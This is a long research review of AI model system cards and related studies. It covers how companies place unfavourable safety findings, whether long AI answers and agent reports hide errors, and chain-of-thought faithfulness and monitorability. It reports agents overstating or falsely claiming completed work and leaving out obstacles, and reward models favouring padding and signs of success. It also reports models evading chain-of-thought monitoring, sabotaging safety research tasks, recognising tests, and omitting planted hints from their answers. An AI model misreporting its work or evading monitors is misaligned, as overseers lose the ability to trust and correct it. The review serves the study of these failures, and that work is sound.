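The chapter's main demonstration tested the model on part of the Firefox 147 browser. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model had discovered, and let it try each group five times. In 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4 per cent), the model used a crash to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, and the rate fell to 4.4 per cent when Anthropic removed them. The test also left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences.

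Anthropic reports the figure of 181 and, on the same two pages, explains how much it depended on two bugs, so anyone who reads the chapter will see the explanation. But the figure also appeared in Anthropic's launch post, and flyingpenguin writes that the press seized on it. People who saw it in the news would have had to turn to page 51 of a different document to learn how much the bugs mattered.

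The blog flyingpenguin objected that the card "discloses and buries" two of the model's failures on page 53. The model could not break into a simulated industrial network, and it found no new exploits in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. A reader who goes straight to the cybersecurity chapter would reach these results in about ten minutes, so the placement mainly affects people who never open that chapter. The blog also reads too much into the results when it concludes that the model cannot compromise any properly patched target.

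These facts make Mythos Preview look less capable, while AISI's findings make Mythos 5 look less safe. A company might play down a failed attack to impress customers, or a monitoring problem to reassure officials, so an evaluator needs to check whether either has been played down.

Much of flyingpenguin's criticism is about missing information. The blog criticizes the chapter for not including a list of the vulnerabilities, their severity or the rate of false alarms, and cutting the other 238 pages would not have supplied these.

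### What do the summaries leave out?

The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card includes a lot of bad news. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also reports worse responses in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and reckless actions that the model seems to know are wrong.

The summary is more one-sided about outside testers. It names two organisations in connection with test results, and both results are favourable. METR agreed with Anthropic about the model's ability to do AI research. Mythos 5 also got the best score yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan for resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

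The summary omits AISI's warning about monitoring and its finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights this finding. The card's section on AISI's alignment tests begins on page 129. The risk could still be small if the older models' rate was tiny, but people who read only the summary won't know to check.

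Four results are too few to establish a pattern. If Anthropic had chosen two of them at random, it would have had a one in six chance of choosing both favourable ones. A proper count would also include the card's other outside tests, such as AISI's work on cybersecurity.

Anthropic has moved some risk information closer to the front of its cards. In the Mythos Preview card, it rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models" on page 14, and the half-page abstract contained no risk ratings. By late May, when it published the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic was opening its cards with an executive summary. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, published on 30 June, it rated the model's alignment risk near the top of the summary, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

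OpenAI's cards can also open with good news and leave a related problem for later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports significant advances in following instructions in its introduction. In Section 3.5, OpenAI notes in one sentence that gpt-5-main did worse than before on tests of whether a model obeys the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. The two statements are compatible, because following an instruction and resisting a conflicting one are different skills, but a business building a product on the model would want to know both. OpenAI was more direct about biological risk, announcing in the introduction that it was treating gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

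### Cards that put bad news first

OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is the best counterexample to burial. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports, it opens with a list of highlights, and several of them are unfavourable:

- Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.
- Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.
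- Both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.
- Both models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had got worse during development, and OpenAI had to adjust them.

The monitoring result is close to what AISI found about Mythos 5, but here it is among the first things a reader sees.

The summary of Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also includes setbacks. Without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests in agent tests at the lowest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated. In longer conversations, its responses to requests about surveillance and influence operations had worsened.

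The same summary rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic raised the rating from "very low". In July, the summary of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Someone who read only the September summary would learn the current rating but not that it had recently gone up.

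### Corrections after publication

Companies sometimes correct a card after most interested people have read it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document about Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, or simulated attacks, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. This matters to anyone relying on that monitoring, but Anthropic put it in the same list of changes as the addition of page numbers.

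Anthropic originally described a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card as covering "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Four days after its first round of corrections, it changed this to "all future frontier models". Adding "frontier" narrowed the commitment as readers of the card would have understood it. Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card, so it was probably correcting an error rather than weakening the commitment. The changelog lists this edit directly after a change to a benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent.

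The list of changes to the Fable 5 card also mixes important and minor edits. On 11 June, after Willison and others had publicised the plan to weaken Fable 5's help for rivals without telling them, Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguard. It also deleted a footnote that it considered no longer relevant, about the alignment properties of models with the old version of the safeguard. The same list includes a switch from British to American spelling.

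All three changelogs are near the front and take a minute or two to read, so they don't hide anything from a new reader. They also give outsiders a record that silent corrections would not. But they are examples of mild dilution because they don't separate changes to a safety claim from changes to spelling. Anthropic could fix this by listing the important changes first.

### Is a longer card better?

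The main argument for long cards is that they contain evidence readers can't get elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic's section on biological and chemical risks was 16 pages long and covered more than ten evaluations, with results for people and other AI models as a baseline. The passage in Meta's card was easy to find, but it mentioned tests designed by experts without giving details or numerical results.

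Simula likewise found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with others, and about contamination (test questions leaking into a model's training data). Mowshowitz thought it made sense for the Opus 4.5 card to include so many capability results, because capability is directly relevant to safety. He contrasted the card with Google's brief one for Gemini 3 Pro, but complained that both companies described tests without publishing the results.

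The argument against long system cards is that few people can use so much evidence. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) focus on the difficulty of comparing models. They collected roughly 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, which would take 33 hours to read at an ordinary pace. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The Fable 5 card is over three times as long, at 97,000 words or more.

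Even someone who read every system card in full would find it hard to compare models. As Campsie and colleagues explain, companies often run different tests, and when they use the same one they may change the tools, the tasks or how long the model can think. Many models also score near the maximum on older benchmarks, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. Harder benchmarks show the differences better, but their scores can't be compared with earlier models' scores on the old ones. Important properties, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, are even harder to score.

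Their solution, published under the name Free Systems, was to put the most useful facts about each model on a short card in the style of a Pokémon card. The Free Systems website now has 28 cards for models from nine companies. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a capability score of 99 and results in interactive reasoning and advanced mathematics. It also gives the word count of OpenAI's original system card. Readers can compare models and look for gaps in what companies report.

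A format this small avoids dilution, but readers depend on Free Systems' judgement of what matters instead of the company's. It also works better for facts that are available for every model. If AISI warns about the monitoring of one model but hasn't published a comparable result for the others, the warning has no obvious place in a side-by-side comparison, even though it may matter more than anything else on the page.

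### What nobody outside can read

For several companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, omitting safety information was a larger problem than burying it. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on R1 had nothing on safety evaluations, and Zhipu's report on GLM-4 had one page on them. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

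The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures omission more broadly by checking whether companies disclose each item on a long list. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Changes to the list and the addition of new companies may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. Because the index doesn't measure how prominent a disclosure is, a company could score well with facts that hardly anyone finds.

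Omissions also limit what readers can learn from Anthropic's long documents. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the internal version of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

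Jurkovic and colleagues read some examples that are missing from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore read all 186 pages carefully and still overestimate the monitoring.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR reports that Anthropic's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions.

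Anthropic redacted much more from METR's next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw extensive private evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

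METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can see this concern but not most of the evidence that would help them judge it.

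A thorough review may require more than unredacted documents. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it had access to the five redacted passages and the draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. If so, adding pages to a disclosure may do little to help readers check it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has at least some of this structure. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", and lists them as headings in the table of contents, so a sceptical reader can find the step they doubt. Testing that step is harder because, as Cotra points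 out, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

### Innocent reasons for length

Much of the length has ordinary explanations. The capabilities chapter of the Fable 5 card covers dozens of benchmarks, from coding to organic chemistry, and Anthropic had to describe two configurations of the model. Anthropic also has to report on the risks covered by its own scaling policy and by a separate compliance framework.

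System cards also have different kinds of readers. A biologist, a software buyer and someone interested in AI welfare may each need a chapter that the other two will skip.

Caution also makes system cards longer. Mowshowitz observes that the cards contain many unsurprising results that need to be there "in case something goes wrong", and he tries to leave them out of his reviews. A company that leaves out a routine test could look negligent if its model later fails in the way that test checks for. Companies do sometimes drop routine results, though. OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing an older set of safety results because its models got nearly everything right and the scores were no longer useful to readers.

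Companies also reuse text across system cards. The Mythos Preview and Fable 5 cards contain the same two paragraphs, word for word, about Anthropic's web crawler and its contractors. Together the paragraphs are only about 150 words, so they add almost nothing to the cards' length, and a new reader may need them.

The contractor paragraph, which covers pay and working conditions, shows how reused text can leave readers uninformed. According to The Next Web, contractors had been using Claude models without the biological weapons filters until April 2026, the month the Mythos Preview card came out. This didn't make the paragraph false, because it never mentioned filters, but a reader who noticed that the text was unchanged in June would have had no reason to ask about them.

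Regular readers learn to skip familiar material. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card, Mowshowitz said he would skip whatever had not changed much, because he had already been through very similar documents for three recent models. This is sensible for someone with 319 pages to read, but a reader who does it could miss a small change, as the investors in *Lazy Prices* did.

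### Is there evidence of intent?

No public evidence seems to show that an AI company lengthened a system card or moved a finding in order to hide it.

The strongest reason for suspicion is the choice of outside results in the Mythos 5 summary, but an editor could have made that choice innocently. METR's result supported one of the card's main risk conclusions, so it belonged in the summary, and an editor could have left out AISI's result on monitoring because Anthropic only partly agreed with it. An innocent explanation would be much less plausible if the summaries of a dozen cards consistently included favourable outside results and omitted unfavourable ones.

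## Do long AI answers and reports make people miss errors?

Longer AI answers can make people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. There is much weaker evidence that length itself hides mistakes, and almost none that AI models write at length in order to hide them. These claims need separate evidence because people can trust a long answer too much even if they have read every word, and a model can pad its answers without trying to hide anything.

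### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of AI explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the part that tested length, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the probability that the model's answer was right for each of 40 questions. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty, and the models got 50 to 63 per cent right.

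The models' explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words with no instruction about length, and 24 to 34 words with an instruction to use as few as possible. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare answers. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

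The extra text in long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that someone would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure, so they contained useful information about errors that was missing from the explanations.

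These participants seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy, though a suspicious reader of a company report may treat it as a warning sign. But the experiment can't show that length hid errors from them, because they could hardly identify wrong answers even when the text was only nine words long. Most knew little about the subjects, and on the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time.

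A few words about certainty had a clearer effect. People were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

All three models are now several generations old. More recent experiments have found related effects, but none varied length alone. They compared explanations with no explanation, or one kind of explanation with another. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

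*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found some evidence against an effect of length: neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how much the assistant persuaded people. The researchers didn't assign lengths at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Overall, the evidence that length raises trust is moderate and rests mainly on one careful experiment with outdated models.

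### Do people catch fewer errors in longer answers?

A small experiment with GPT-5 tested this more directly. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking questions. In seven answers, the researchers changed the final conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers later sorted them into three groups by length.

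| Estimated share (95% interval) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Tossing a coin would have caught half of the wrong answers, since each judgement was a yes or no. Participants caught fewer than half of the short and long ones, although they could have caught every error by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it.

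The advantage of medium-length answers may not be real. Each of the three groups had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one easy question could have produced most of the difference, and the intervals overlap. Even the longest answer would fill less than half a page. If the pattern held for other answers, very short ones would be about as risky as long ones, perhaps because readers have less to check.

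*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that when students were confused, longer replies from AI tutors tended to be followed by lower understanding and more confusion. The length may not be the cause, since harder problems may both need longer replies and leave students more confused. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after controlling for length, so content probably matters too.

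### Checking an agent's work

An agent that works for an hour can leave a much longer record than any single answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can review them, and that users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. This is a position paper, but other researchers have observed people trying to review agents' work.

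*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people used the agent for three set tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Many participants in the study complained that the display was wordy and repetitive. But the study didn't test a shorter display, so it can't show how many errors participants would have caught with less to read.

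The second study tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each design, so some of this gap may be because some errors were easier to spot. Judging by their comments, several participants accepted a wrong answer because the overall process looked reasonable. A summary can therefore also hide an error by leaving out the step where it happened.

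In the third study, new participants judged recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-5, half with the original display and half with a redesigned one. The redesign kept the full record and added highlights, a short summary and a linked list of requirements and assumptions. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, only two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 errors with each display, and that both extra correct judgements were about answers that were right.

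Participants found errors faster with the redesign, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the redesign and 3.6 with the original display. This was the only difference whose 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero, and only narrowly. The redesign may have given people false confidence, because it showed a green tick beside any requirement marked complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong.

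### Errors in short work

People also miss errors when there is very little to read. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code for two of the functions had a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

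Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experienced programmers did better, but people who often used AI agents did not.

Laziness doesn't explain most of the failures, because participants did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases. But this checking addressed a risk relevant to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence of the defect in 35. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more in other ways. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would.

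Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Time spent on the task was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

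A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is tentative. If the effect is real, people could read the rest of an agent's report more critically after an early admission of failure, and less critically after a long list of successes.

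The functions were all short, and the researchers didn't vary their length. A passing check misled participants because it looked like proof that the code worked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of length either, because each new design changed several things at once. Friedman and colleagues' small experiment is the closest test, so the evidence that length hides errors is weak.

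### How training can reward padding

AI models can learn to write long answers without anyone intending it. A common form of training works like this:

1. A model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person or another AI model picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices and gives every answer a score.
4. The developer trains the original model to write answers that score highly.

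The usual formula for the third step sets the probability that a grader prefers answer A to answer B at

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose graders choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. To match their choices, the reward model must score the longer answer 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. A real improvement that graders prefer 60 per cent of the time also adds 0.41, so training rewards padding as much as the improvement, and padding may be easier to learn.

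Graders seem to prefer longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on these preferences may make models overly convincing. In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained models with a reward based only on length and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed. An AI grader preferred the concise answers to the model's standard ones 23 per cent of the time, and the detailed answers to the standard ones 64 per cent of the time.

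Later work suggests that the problem persisted in 2025. Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Reward models scored the answer with more of the feature higher in over 60 per cent of cases, and their rankings often differed from people's. Developers can subtract points for length, so reward models that favour long answers need not produce a long-winded model.

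Most of the 2026 evidence is about a different bias, in which graders reward signs of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to simulate the results of an agent's actions. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. Such judges aren't always easy to fool, though. In another test that the paper cites, a fixed persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

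Some users have noticed the same bias in the finished models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that AI outputs are improving faster in appearance than in quality, especially on work that is hard to check. Models biased towards length and apparent success would pad their reports and leave out failures.

### What do agents leave out of their reports?

Agents' reports on their own work often contain false or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one such claim in 37 per cent of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated the success of the work.

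The false claims often appeared beside true ones. One agent reported "Done" after it had merged some changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result to the wrong place. A reader who confirmed that the tests had passed would have had more reason to believe the rest of the report.

Yang and colleagues didn't study whether longer reports were less honest. Simply comparing long and short reports could mislead, because longer reports usually make more claims. If each claim independently had a 5 per cent chance of being false, a report with six claims would have a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one false claim, and a report with 20 would have a 64 per cent chance.

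Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on tasks such as a security audit, in which the agent had to review every file in a collection. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review 53 per cent of the time, didn't mention the unread files 28 per cent of the time, and admitted that the review was incomplete 20 per cent of the time.

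Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record didn't support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

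AI agents may leave some problems out of their reports because they overlooked them in their own long records. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine the records of 95 failed runs. In 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.

Recent system cards also cover honesty. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the Fable 5 card for engineers, the model summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 misled the user in about 75 per cent of its incomplete reviews. The two figures measure different things, but a good score on one honesty test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

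In its card for the next pair of models, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring. OpenAI's warning that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol leave out obstacles is more direct evidence about work reports.

These findings are good evidence that agents misreport their work through false statements and omissions, but none of them shows a model lengthening a report to hide a failure.

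Models could bury failures more often if developers train them to disclose every failure but still reward reports that look successful. A model could satisfy both demands by mentioning the failure near the end of a long report, much as Mythos 5 disclosed its self-deleting script only in its final message. Smyth and colleagues' test probably wouldn't detect this, because it counts a disclosure anywhere in the final message or the saved report as an admission.

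## Does a longer chain of thought reveal more?

An agent's chain of thought may mention a problem that its final report leaves out. A longer chain of thought doesn't consistently reveal more or less than a shorter one. It gives an observer more to check, but much of the extra text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and the one sentence that matters may be hard to find. The extra text helps most when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, length is a poor guide to how much the chain of thought reveals.

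### The hint test

Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in 2025, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. Young's version works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
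3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. In those cases, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share that do is the faithfulness rate.

Chen and colleagues measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. According to Young, the rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the models weren't leaving out the hints just to save space.

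Difficulty may explain part of this, because a hard question could make reasoning both longer and less faithful. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reasoning was consistently harder to monitor on harder tasks. But length isn't a reliable sign of difficulty. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite research in which length often depended on how closely a problem resembled the model's training data.

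Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across the 12 models. Four of them show why:

| Model | Median length of reasoning (tokens) | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 951 | 84.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 993 | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 3,290 | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 3,818 | 56.9% |

These are different models with different training, so the comparison can't show whether any one of them would be more candid if it wrote more.

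### Ordinary questions

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?"

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one response, its reasoning was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these arguments might find it reasonable, and would need to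 see both to notice that the model had changed its standards.

The study used 4,834 pairs of questions. It counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, in a direction that matched a wider bias towards yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Across the models, the correlation between length and unfaithfulness was 0.009, so length explained less than 0.01 per cent of the variation.

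Claude became slightly less faithful when the researchers raised its token limit to 64,000. Under the lower limit, it had declined to answer some questions for lack of information, but now it wrote more and made up reasons to answer yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that this could look like rationalisation. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began.

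### Hints that disappear from the answer

Sometimes a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), this happened in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. The model acknowledged the hint in both places in 32.4 per cent of cases, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent.

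A hint mentioned only in the reasoning is omitted for users who see just the answer, and closer to buried for those who can also read the reasoning, which typically runs to thousands of tokens. Models mentioned a leaked answer key only in their reasoning 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 38.7 per cent for a professor's opinion.

The study found these mentions by searching for keywords. This method can miss paraphrases, and it can also count irrelevant text because some of the keywords, such as "evaluation", "source" and "pattern", are common words. A long chain of thought is more likely than a short answer to contain a keyword by chance, so the gap between the two may be smaller than it appears.

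### When more reasoning helps

The main evidence that length helps comes from OpenAI, where Melody Guan and colleagues reported in December 2025 that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They measured monitorability, meaning what an observer can detect from the reasoning, even if it isn't a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

Their score, which Xiong and colleagues also use, multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that gets 80 per cent of each right scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

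Xiong and colleagues, who studied only two small models, found that allowing longer responses during training could limit gains in monitorability even when it improved performance. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, which concerns the length of a particular chain of thought rather than the length allowed in training. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly had mixed effects, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse.

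A more useful question may be whether the model needs to write anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, and models often used these without mentioning them. Others required work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

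METR collected 21,272 runs in which the models couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning. In all but three, the reasoning showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. This is encouraging for safety, because planning sabotage, for instance, probably requires written reasoning too.

METR then had another AI model judge, without seeing the clue, whether the first model had used it. The judge caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that hadn't. But even a detector this good would produce many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If ten runs in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, it would flag about 48, and someone would have to read all 48 to find the ten. The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the prompts METR used to make the models rely on the clues could also have made them mention the clues more often.

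Much of a long chain of thought may be unnecessary for reaching the answer. Hu and colleagues report that when models review their reasoning, they mostly confirm their first answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues altered one step at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. According to Young, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues found that steps had less and less influence beyond a point 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain. In a chain of 3,818 tokens, roughly the last 570 to 1,150 would hardly affect the answer.

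### Verbosity as completeness

In 2025, Meek and colleagues measured the "verbosity" of AI reasoning, by which they meant how completely it stated the factors needed for the task, not how many words it used. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's income, debts and postcode. One sentence that mentions all three would score higher than a page about income and debts that leaves out the postcode.

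Meek and colleagues measured monitorability by combining verbosity with faithfulness. According to Young's summary, their main finding was that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea called coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same answer. It measures coverage separately from legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Adding a missing step improves coverage, but repetition can reduce legibility. Condensing the text can also reduce legibility, which may be the problem with Mythos 5's "denser" reasoning. The models tested scored well on both measures, although neither is designed to test a model that deliberately evades monitoring.

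In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a model may leave out the hint in the hint test because any written explanation has to simplify what happens inside the model. To test this, they asked small models the same questions many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention the hint.

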